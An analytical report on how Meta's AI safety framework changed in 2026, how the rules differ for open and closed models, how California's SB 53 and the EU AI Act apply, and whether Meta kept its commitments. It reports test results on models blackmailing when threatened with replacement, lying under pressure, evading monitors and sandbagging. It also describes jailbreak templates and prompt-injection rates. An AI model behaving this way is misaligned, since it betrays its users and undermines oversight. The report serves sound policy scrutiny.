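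A company could reasonably object that none of this matters if other developers have already published equally capable models. Thinking Machines relied on this argument when it released Inkling. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a UK AI Security Institute analysis in which open models trailed closed ones on hacking tasks by only four to seven months. The safeguards around a closed model may therefore lose much of their value within a year, whatever its developer does. But every developer can make the same comparison, and the Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each release looks acceptable beside the last one while the total danger grows. A promise to add no significant risk to what is already available becomes easier to keep each time somebody else publishes a stronger model.

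## How did Meta's written safety commitments change when it closed its best model?

Meta replaced its safety framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. It dropped its plain promises to stop developing the most dangerous models and not to release models one risk level lower. It also extended the framework to more models and more kinds of danger, published its first numerical limits and promised regular reports. Outsiders could hardly have detected a breach of the old framework, but they could detect breaches of about six promises in the new one, all about what Meta publishes.

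Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 and appears to be the current one. Its change log lists the most important changes but leaves out several others, including some that make the policy stricter.

### Three levels of risk

In both versions, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little training. For each outcome, it describes threat scenarios, which are specific ways a model could help cause that outcome. Its staff test a model for the abilities those scenarios require, then assign it to one of three risk thresholds.

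| Level | | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Trigger | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| | Response | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
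| High | Trigger | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario but doesn't enable it | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
| | Response | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate ("or lower" in 2026) | Trigger | No significant uplift | The model could not substantially contribute |
| | Response | "Release" | "Deploy" |

Under Meta's 2025 definition, a model can "uniquely enable" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. To "substantially contribute", a model only has to be a material factor. Suppose a model cut the time a skilled group needed to make a weapon from three years to one. If the group could have made the weapon anyway, the model did not uniquely enable the scenario, but it did substantially contribute to it.

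The old critical level was almost impossible to reach, because an attacker can nearly always do without any particular model when several companies have models of similar ability. The definition also covered only risks that Meta could not mitigate "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta could keep a model below the critical level by proposing a narrower deployment, or by planning safeguards so heavy that the model would be of little use.

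Meta kept that escape route for deployment but closed it for development, which makes its commitments stricter. A model now counts as critical if it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe while Meta is still building it, for example if someone steals the weights or the model acts dangerously inside the company.

The high level changed less than the change log suggests. Meta writes there that it replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for both high and critical models. But the old high level required significant uplift, not unique enablement, and the model in the example above would probably have counted as high under either version.

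### What Meta stopped promising

Meta wrote in 2025 that if it could not reduce the risk of a critical-risk model, it "will stop development" and take the measures in its table of risk levels. The 2026 introduction repeats this sentence without the words about stopping.

The old prohibitions were weaker than their labels, though. "Stop development" began as a pause, during which Meta would look for other barriers to the model causing a catastrophe. If it found one, it could add a new threat scenario to the framework and rate the model again, possibly at a lower level. If it found none, it would resume development once it had adequate mitigations. Under "Do not release", the only measure in the table was to reduce the risk to moderate. Meta could therefore release a model under either version if its safeguards succeeded.

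The new framework is less clear than the old one about what happens when safeguards don't work. In one passage, Meta writes that it will continue developing a critical model only after it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is about as strict as the old rule. In the table, however, Meta allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it doesn't define. Meta could follow the looser condition and still claim to have kept to its policy.

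The rules on access also became vaguer. In 2025 Meta said that only "a small number of experts" could access a critical model, and only a core research team could access a high-risk one. If hundreds of people had access, an employee could have recognized that as a violation. In 2026 Meta promised to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls", which almost any extra control would satisfy.

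Meta also removed the sentence saying it intended to keep releasing models openly. In the new version, it still describes openness as good for transparency and lists model weights among the things it shares "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework". Removing the sentence didn't break a promise, but the change log doesn't record the removal.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the new framework, called it "significantly updated and more rigorous". It described the additional risks and reports but did not mention that the framework no longer included "Stop" and "Do not release". "More rigorous" fairly describes the testing and reporting, but is a poor description of what Meta will do when a test goes badly.

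### Which models and dangers now count

The old framework might not have applied to Muse Spark at all. In its list of definitions, Meta limited "frontier AI" to models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (the introduction used "match or exceed"). Under that definition, a company that trails its competitors has no frontier models and therefore no duties under the framework, and Alexandr Wang himself placed Muse Spark below the leading tier.

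Under the new definition, Meta counts a model as frontier if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in any of the dangerous areas. A model also counts if it is likely to be at least as advanced as one Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, or if training it took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Meta's next flagship should therefore qualify even if OpenAI and Google are well ahead, though a small model could still fall outside the definition.

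Meta also changed the baseline it uses to judge a danger, an improvement that the change log omits. In 2025 an outcome counted only if nobody could already bring it about "with existing tools and resources". Those resources would include other companies' AI, so each new model on the market could make Meta's next one look less dangerous. In 2026 Meta compares against a world in which people have no general-purpose AI, so it can no longer dismiss a danger on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot offers the same help. The new baseline is inconsistent with Meta's definition of an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have the model with a control group that can still use existing AI models.

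The first cyberattack outcome in Meta's old framework was a fully automated break-in to a large corporate network that had every update installed, multi-factor login and state-of-the-art protection. A model could have broken into many ordinary companies without meeting this definition. In the new version, the target needs only security "typical for that class of environment", but the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

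Loss of control is a new category. Meta defines it as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could significantly affect the world, and have no feasible way of regaining that ability. Meta focuses on two failures that could lead to loss of control, which are becoming unable to judge a model's safety before deployment and becoming unable to monitor it in operation.

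Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. It starts with fairly simple abilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a human professional at least two hours, performing differently on safety tests when given a reason to, or pursuing a competing side task without doing the main task noticeably worse. A model that can do any of these goes on to harder tests of whether it can do the research of a senior engineer who improves Meta's AI, or recognise monitoring systems and evade them undetected.

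Meta writes that loss of control may be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use only by its own staff, so the choice between open and closed release matters least in this part of the policy. Meta also lists nuclear and radiological weapons and the automated control of physical machinery as emerging risks, but has not yet set thresholds for them.

### The numerical limits

In 2025 Meta argued that the science of testing was not robust enough to provide definitive numerical measures of uplift, and left the judgement to experts in its own governance process. The new framework includes several numbers, but Meta calls most of them examples and reserves the right to revise them.

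The limits for biology use BioTIER, a set of questions, some of which cover information useful for making biological weapons. A model above the moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time when asked directly, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use a typical range of attacks meant to break its safeguards.

The 40 per cent figure is a substantial hurdle if Meta's phrase "against all adversarial attacks" means that 40 per cent of the questions must withstand every attack in the set. It is much weaker if the model only needs to reach 40 per cent against each attack separately, because a user can try several. With three unrelated attacks, each succeeding 60 per cent of the time, a question would withstand all three only about 6 per cent of the time. Real attacks often fail on the same questions, so the true figure would be higher, but it could still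 be far below 40 per cent. In the same passage, Meta also requires "reliable refusal", which is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 40 per cent or less.

For hacking, Meta starts with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. It measures "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If the model stays below 75 per cent in every category of simple challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower. This threshold is easy to reach, because a model that solved a challenge on only 13 per cent of single attempts would reach 75 per cent over ten.

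A model that reaches the trigger is provisionally rated high-risk, and Meta promises not to proceed with that deployment until it has run harder tests. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model gets through a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software. This is one of the clearest "if-then" rules in the document, although Meta garbled the inequality in one sentence stating it.

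The other two limits concern a model's behaviour, and apply once it reaches certain levels of ability in the loss-of-control tests. Meta requires at least 40 per cent on MASK and at most 50 per cent on a test it calls Agent Misalignment, without explaining either. MASK, a public test of honesty, records a model's answer to a question in a neutral setting, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer when a prompt pushes it to lie. If the score is the share of cases without a lie, a model could pass while lying in up to 60 per cent of them.

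The other test is presumably Agentic Misalignment, a set of simulations published by Anthropic. The model acts as an assistant at a fictional company and faces pressure, such as a threat to replace it, that might lead it to blackmail someone or leak secrets. If so, a limit of 50 per cent would allow such behaviour in half the runs. Both tests deliberately provoke misconduct, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use. The limits are still undemanding for a company that wants billions of people to trust its assistant with their affairs.

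### How the tests differ for open and closed models

Meta tests each model against the attacks its release would allow. For a closed model, these are attempts to trick it with prompts sent through the paid interface. For an open model, or a closed one that customers may fine-tune, Meta also considers attackers who train the model further.

In its hacking tests, Meta uses the base model if only its own staff will have access. Before offering a model in its apps or through an API, it tests the model with tools and supporting software that might make it better at hacking. If Meta plans to publish the weights, it also fine-tunes the model for the tests. More generally, when Meta is considering an open release, it promises to train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable anyone could make it.

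The same weights can therefore receive a lower risk rating as a closed service than as a download, which fits Wang's account of Muse Spark. If Meta tests a model for a closed launch and later releases the weights, it needs to run new tests.

The 2025 framework also took account of how Meta planned to release a model, but less specifically. Its examples of safeguards were fine-tuning, misuse filters, blocking users based on country or sanctions, and staged release. None of these gives much lasting protection once the weights are public, which was a serious weakness because Meta was then publishing its best models.

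The 80 and 40 per cent limits in the new version apply only to refusals. Meta still sets no figure for how much hostile training an open model has to withstand, or for how dangerous it is allowed to become afterwards.

### Counting the promises

The table lists the main reporting and revision promises in the 2026 framework. A breach counts as provable if outsiders could demonstrate it from public events or documents.

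| What Meta promises | Date or trigger | Main hedge | Provable breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a preparedness report | Each closed or open frontier release | "in a timely manner", "as appropriate" | Yes, if no report appears |
| Cover the risk level, test results, safeguards and reasons for release | Each report | Meta may redact trade secrets | Yes |
| Update the report | A material change in risk, such as a major incident or a move from closed to open | "promptly" | Yes |
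| Publish a model spec, describing how Meta intends its models to behave | None | No deadline | No |
| Publish tests of each model against the spec | Reports that follow the spec | Nothing is due until the spec exists | Yes |
| Report on risks from internal use | "regularly" | "as appropriate", and only to the authorities | No |
| Update the framework | At least every twelve months | None | Yes |
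| Justify changes to the framework | Each update | "timely" | Yes |

The full count includes promises that are definite, have a date or trigger, and are within Meta's control. It excludes statements worded with "intend", "plan", "aim" or "may". All the required contents of a report count as one promise.

By this measure, the 2026 framework contains six promises that outsiders could show Meta had broken. It contains about six more that outsiders would know were broken only if Meta or an insider told them. Meta promises to deploy dangerous models only with validated safeguards, to develop critical ones only under similar conditions, and to hold back a model that reaches the hacking trigger until Meta has run the harder tests. It also promises to apply its numerical limits, to assess more capable models before trying them on a small share of users, and to have the chief AI officer approve each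 deployment.

The 2025 framework has no promises of the first kind and four of the second: stopping development of critical models, not releasing high-risk ones, and the two limits on who could have access. The public could have seen Meta release a model, but Meta had not promised to publish the model's risk rating, and the framework gave no number to compare it with. Splitting or merging some of these promises could change the totals slightly, but it would be hard to reach a count that favors the older version.

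The hedges matter most for timing, because "in a timely manner" could mean launch day or a month later, and Meta would clearly breach the commitment only if it never published a report. Meta also decides which models count as frontier and which modifications are "non-material" and so don't require a new report. This gives a company that releases a new version every month or two a good deal of discretion.

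The framework now identifies who makes the decisions, which the 2025 version left to an unspecified "leadership team". The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a model's pre-safeguard risk level, and either can approve a deployment or demand more work, although another passage requires the chief AI officer's approval. This makes responsibility easier to trace, but the chief AI officer is Wang, who runs the division that builds the models. The person under most pressure to launch a model therefore also has the final say on whether it is safe. Employees' reports of violations will eventually reach him, the director and an internal governance team. Meta promises to protect those employees from retaliation and let them remain anonymous.

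The yearly update is the most precise of these commitments, whatever their legal force. Meta has to publish a new version by 7 April 2027, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that Meta hasn't been following it. Meta replaced the first version two months later than a yearly deadline would have allowed. It must also publish a justification for each future change. Its latest change log describes the changes but gives almost no reasons for them.

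### The plan to involve independent directors

Under the April framework, Meta's board has general oversight but no stated role in setting release criteria. In his essay of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta "is implementing" a structure in which its "independent board of directors" would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He didn't think it was in anyone's interest for him or any other person to be the sole decision-maker, and he encouraged other developers to do something similar.

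The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters report from the same day, described this as something Meta would do and said the company's independent directors would hold the power. In September, Wang called for AI developers in general to have independent oversight of their safety criteria for launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Meta's directors may have taken up the power since then, but the company does not appear to have announced this or added the power to its framework.

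Even if Meta has adopted it, the directors would be overseeing Zuckerberg, who controls about 60.6 per cent of the votes while owning 13.4 per cent of the company, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). A shareholder with a majority of the votes can ordinarily choose the directors.

In October, Zuckerberg and a special committee of Meta's independent directors disagreed over the terms of a plan to create non-voting shares, which would let Meta raise money for AI without diluting his control. The committee proposed that his extra votes lapse in certain circumstances, such as his death or departure from the company. CNA reports that Zuckerberg indicated he would not support this or anything else that would cost him voting control. The committee did recommend a deal that limited how quickly he could sell his new shares.

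Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice filed with the US securities regulator, records that seven holding companies, most of them under the Chan Zuckerberg name, approved the change in writing on 20 October. They held about 56.1 per cent of the votes, so Meta did not need a meeting or any other shareholder's consent.

Directors in that position could still slow a reckless release, ask awkward questions and create a record that a court or a journalist might later see. They would be a stronger check if Meta wrote their role into the framework and stated in each preparedness report whether the directors had approved the criteria and found that the model met them. Outsiders could then tell when Meta had released a model without the directors' approval.

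## Which duties does the law place on Meta whether its models are open or closed?

Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights closed explains little of what it promised in April 2026. California's law had been in force for three months by then, and it requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new frontier model, whether or not the weights are open. The European Union exempts some open-source models from some of its rules, but not the models it considers most dangerous. If Muse Spark was large enough for these laws to apply, Meta would have had nearly all the same duties even if it had released the weights at launch.

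### Who has to comply in California

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models, and then convened a working group to develop another approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). He approved the resulting law on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

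*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the policy archive AGORA's copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A large frontier developer is one that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

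Meta easily passes the revenue test. The computing test is harder to judge, because Meta does not appear to have published how much computing it used to train Muse Spark. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so ordinary training would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations only after about 400 trillion tokens. Meta said it had trained Llama 4 on a little over 30 trillion. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, also counts and can take a lot of computing. Even so, Spark Open and the closed Spark 1.2 could both fall below the threshold.

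A single model above the threshold is enough to make Meta a large frontier developer. Meta very probably has one, since it forecast capital spending of at least $70 billion for 2025 and has since trained Muse Wonder, which is larger than Spark. But it must publish a report only for each model that qualifies. The open Muse Glimmer is almost certainly too small, and the closed Muse Ember presumably is too.

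### What SB 53 requires

A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

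The law requires the framework to cover ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, outside assessment and the response to incidents, but lets the developer set its own safety standards. The developer must then comply with the framework it wrote. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The developer must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. This deadline is stricter than Meta's own promise to report "in a timely manner". For a company of Meta's size, the report must summarise the risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The company may lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

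A developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. It must also send the office summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

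A developer that breaks these rules, including by not following its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Meta's capital spending forecast for 2025 works out to about $1 million every seven minutes, so the fine is a weak deterrent unless a court counts many violations. A public lawsuit by the state might worry Meta more. SB 53 does not let the state block a release.

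### Open weights under SB 53

The statute has no exemption for open models. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Anyone who downloads the weights can do all of these, so publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment, just as selling access does.

One required part of the framework does depend on whether the weights are released. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased" weights from theft or tampering, so this duty covers Muse Wonder but not Spark Open.

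Incident reporting applies to both open and closed models, but it will probably miss more incidents with open ones, because the reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident and the developer can't monitor downloaded copies. The first type of incident listed is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, that causes death or injury. That makes little sense for weights that anyone may download and alter.

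SB 53 might not require another report when a developer publishes exactly the same weights it has been using for a closed service, because the model would arguably be neither new nor substantially modified. This gap matters for Meta, which sells a model first and opens it later. Meta's own framework is stricter, since in it Meta promises an update when a closed model becomes open. Meta also gave Spark Open extra safety training, which may or may not be a substantial modification. SB 53 leaves developers to explain in their own frameworks what counts as one.

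### How much of Meta's framework came from the law

Meta's April framework doesn't mention SB 53, whereas Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it. But several of Meta's additions follow the statute closely. Meta's framework and the statute both use a threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" and count later training towards it. Both also provide for summaries of risk from internal use, yearly reviews and published justifications for changes. Meta describes a channel for employees to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase from the statute's whistleblower section.

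The new risks in Meta's framework also fit SB 53. Meta added loss of control, which corresponds to a model evading control in the statute, and listed nuclear and radiological weapons as emerging risks. Meta's new baseline, a world without general-purpose AI, also has a counterpart in SB 53, which excludes information that people could already get from a source "other than a foundation model".

So much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, and SB 53 explains these promises better than the closure of Muse Spark does. Other explanations are possible, because developers began publishing such policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR, and Meta had agreed at Seoul to publish its own. SB 53 also doesn't explain Meta's promise of a model spec, its numerical limits or its separate tests for open and closed release.

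SB 53 may also have encouraged Meta to drop its old promises to stop developing some models and not to release others. From January 2026, a large developer could be sued for breaking its own framework, which gave it a reason to replace flat prohibitions with conditions. Meta did this three months later. There is no direct evidence that this was Meta's motive, but every developer covered by the law has the same incentive.

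### Europe's rules and the open-source exemption

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties apply when a company places a model on the European market, so a company can avoid them by keeping the model out.

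According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, providers of open-source models don't have to keep the documentation, inform other businesses or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still have to follow copyright law and publish the training summary.

Few of Meta's releases would have qualified for the open-source exemption. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the Commission's guidelines require a free and open-source licence, no charge for the model, and public information on its architecture, parameters and use. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a licence fails if it demands separate permission above a certain number of users. Llama's licence does this at 700 million users. Spark Open's licence has a resale limit based on revenue rather than users, but the limit leads to a commercial agreement,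 which is hard to reconcile with the same test. Glimmer's Apache licence should pass. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree.

The exemption disappears if a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. By the same rule of thumb, Spark Open would reach that threshold after about 40 trillion tokens, close to what Meta reported for Llama 4, and reinforcement learning would add to the compute total. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the Commission can also designate a smaller model based on criteria such as its number of users and its autonomy. This could matter for a model Meta puts into WhatsApp.

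Providers of these models, open or closed, must notify the European Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure, as the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

Someone who modifies an open model can take on duties too, but usually only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so the people most likely to make an open model dangerous will almost never count as its provider under this test, though other laws may still apply to them.

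### What the Commission can do since August 2026

These duties had no enforcer for the first year. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the office now has a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, a channel where businesses that build on a model can report its provider, and a panel of 60 independent experts.

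Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, the maximum fine is several billion dollars, thousands of times California's penalty for one violation.

The power to order a recall is much more effective against a closed model such as Muse Wonder, because Meta can't retrieve downloaded copies of Spark Open.

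### Meta's refusal to sign the European code

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply. It covers transparency and copyright and, only for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Kaplan objected to the code because it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies hoping to build on them. In the reported statement, he did not say which measures went too far. OpenAI had said it would sign the code.

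Meta has the same legal duties under the EU's AI Act as companies that signed the code of practice. By not signing, it gave up the presumption that following the code means complying with the Act, so it has to prove compliance by other means. The Commission also said it would impose stricter controls on companies that refused to sign, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Refusing had few consequences for Meta until August 2026, because the Commission couldn't enforce the rules before then.

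Providers that follow the code's safety chapter adopt a safety framework, identify systemic risks and work out scenarios in which those risks might occur. Meta's April 2026 framework takes a similar approach to catastrophic risks. This suggests that Meta objected more to the Commission setting the terms than to the work itself.

Meta did sign a different European code in July 2026, as Reinisch (2026) announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. That code is about labelling AI-generated content, not whether a model is safe to publish.

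### New York and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act is a second state law on frontier models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* and WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (both 2026).

On 29 September 2026, Meta and five other companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Federal law and conflicting federal contracts override SB 53, but such an accord is unlikely to count as either. However, if Meta wrote the auditor or the committee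 into its framework, California could enforce that commitment.

### Which of Meta's promises the law now reaches

Meta's framework makes six promises whose breach outsiders could prove. SB 53 independently requires some version of four of them: publishing a report, including certain contents in it, reviewing the framework each year and justifying changes to it. The other two, updating a report when the risk changes and publishing tests against the model spec, have no direct equivalent in the law. The state can probably still enforce them, because Meta put them in a framework it must follow.

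The same rule matters even more for promises that Meta could break without outsiders noticing, such as deploying a dangerous model only with validated safeguards, or holding one back until it has passed harder hacking tests. The law doesn't require Meta to watch for malicious hacking through its products, but Meta promises to do so in its framework. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, so investigators could check it.

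This protection may not extend to every Muse model. Meta's framework also covers some models below SB 53's computing threshold. If Meta broke a promise about one of those models, its lawyers could argue that the law did not apply. A court would also struggle to enforce vague promises, such as keeping risks within "acceptable levels".

SB 53 mostly does not cover promises made outside the framework. It would not have required Meta to publish the weights of Spark 1.2, for example. But it does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Zuckerberg's August statement about giving independent directors a say over safety criteria were untrue, the state might have a case even though the plan isn't in the framework.

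The table sorts the main legal duties by whether they change when Meta publishes a model's weights. It assumes that the model is large enough for the duty to apply.

| Duty | Law | Does it depend on release type? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased weights as the framework describes | SB 53 | Yes. It ends when Meta publishes the weights. |
| Keep technical documentation and inform businesses that build on the model | AI Act | Yes. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. |
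| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | AI Act | Yes, with the same exemption. |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | SB 53 | No |
| Publish a report by the day of deployment | SB 53 | No, though opening an unchanged closed model may not require a new one. |
| Report critical safety incidents | SB 53 | No, but Meta will discover fewer of them with an open model. |
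| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | SB 53 | No |
| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content | AI Act | No |
| Notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, then test and secure it | AI Act | No |

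## Has Meta kept its new commitments so far?

Meta has mostly kept its April 2026 commitments for its first two closed models, Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1. It published a long risk report on each, and both models scored within Meta's numerical limits. However, the first report appears to omit something Meta had promised to include. It is still unsettled whether Meta has kept its commitments on open models or after an incident in August.

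In the table, "unclear" means that the wording allows two answers or that the decisive facts have yet to be established.

| Promise | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report on Muse Spark "in a timely manner" | Kept, on a loose reading | The report is dated 20 days after launch |
| Report on Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept | The report is dated on launch day |
| Required contents of the Muse Spark report | Apparently broken in one respect | It omits findings from early trials on users |
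| Numerical limits | Kept | Both models met them, Muse Spark only narrowly on one |
| Harder hacking tests before release | Kept, on Meta's account | Meta and an outside firm ran them |
| Reports and fine-tuning tests for open models | Unclear | Meta says only that Muse Spark Open met its criteria |
| Updated report after a major incident | Unclear | Both reports predate the August disclosure |
| Model spec, and tests against it | Not yet testable | Meta set no deadline |
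| Internal-use risk reports | Not testable by outsiders | They go only to the authorities |
| Yearly update of the framework | Not yet testable | It is due by 7 April 2027 |

### What was public on launch day

When Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, it wrote that it was "detailing" its safety work and listed the model's preparedness report alongside the new framework. It described the report in the present tense, as containing "all of our evaluation results", but the report is dated 28 April.

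Meta may have published a first version of the report on launch day and revised it later, or it may have announced the report 20 days before anyone outside the company could read it. The report's table of contents lists no change log, so it's unclear what the public could read on 8 April.

Under either account, Meta can say it kept its promise to report "in a timely manner", because it set no specific deadline. But the framework also refers to the report "published alongside the model's closed or open release", which sounds like the same day. California's law requires a report by the day of deployment, if Muse Spark is large enough for the law to apply.

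The delay would matter because Meta's launch post described the model's safety more favourably than its report did. In the post, Meta claimed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured", but in the report it acknowledged weaknesses against several kinds of attack. An automated attacker that could adapt its approach over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to produce prohibited content 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 37.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material the model reads, succeeded 11.7 per cent of the time against Muse Spark and 0.2 per cent against Claude.

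Meta did better with its next model, Muse Spark 1.1, whose report is dated 9 July, the day Meta released the model. The new version needed its own report because outside developers could now connect it to their own tools through an API, and Meta considered that wider access in its assessment.

### High risk in chemistry and biology

Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after. Meta's framework allows a model to be released if safeguards reduce its risk to that level.

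The most direct evidence came from 44 tasks that experts had chosen as steps likely to stop an attacker who had no help. Fifteen concerned chemical threats, sixteen concerned biological threats, and thirteen were practical, such as planning an attack or keeping it secret. Meta ran the tasks on an isolated group of computers, using a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training. This version still often refused, so the testers added instructions that overrode its refusals. They counted an answer as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned half the available points on average.

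Muse Spark reached that level on 10 chemical, 8 biological and 12 practical tasks. Meta treated these results as a lower bound because the model had no internet access or other tools. Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out the model making a substantial contribution to a real attack.

Weaknesses in the scoring could have made the model look more dangerous than it was. The experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attempt, so Meta left those "critical failures" out of the reported scores. An answer could therefore earn most of the points and still contain an error that would make the attack fail. Another AI model graded the answers, including its own.

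That grader was an open-weight model that Meta did not name. It reached the same level on 8 chemical, 9 biological and 12 practical tasks, so by Meta's own measure people could already download a model about as dangerous in these areas as Muse Spark. This suggests that closing one more model would have reduced the overall danger only modestly, though the framework rightly doesn't allow Meta to lower a rating on those grounds. The result is still consistent with Alexandr Wang's statement that biological risk helped persuade Meta to keep Muse Spark closed.

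Meta's safeguards include refusals, measures to deter people who keep trying to misuse the model, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Meta published results for the refusals but withheld details of the rest, saying that disclosure would weaken them. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot verify much of the basis for the final "moderate or lower" rating.

### The scores beside the limits

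The framework has numerical limits for refusals and two kinds of misconduct. The table compares these limits with the results Meta reported in April and July.

| Test | Limit | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER: refusing dangerous biology questions | At least 80% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| MASK: staying honest under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful acts in simulated jobs | At most 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% |

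The BioTIER limit falls to 40 per cent when testers attack the safeguards. Meta tried five attacks on Muse Spark. One told the model to play an unrestricted character, one placed the question inside encyclopaedia text, and one used poetry. The other two added strings of characters that researchers had optimised to break other models. Muse Spark's refusal rate ranged from 92.6 to 99.2 per cent across the five attacks.

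Muse Spark meets that limit even under the strictest reading, in which a question counts as a pass only if the model withstands every attack on it. The failure rates for the five attacks add up to about 18 per cent, so even if no two attacks succeeded on the same question, the model would have withstood all five on about 82 per cent of the questions.

Those attacks were easy, however. All five were static, meaning Meta applied a fixed template to every question and did not adjust it when the model refused. Meta wrote that it would investigate adaptive attacks on chemical and biological questions in future. Adaptive attackers succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time on other prohibited requests, although that test covered the model alone, without the filters in Meta's products. Muse Spark therefore met the numerical target, but the evidence is weaker that Meta kept its broader promise to withhold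 a high-risk model unless it has "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can resist attack.

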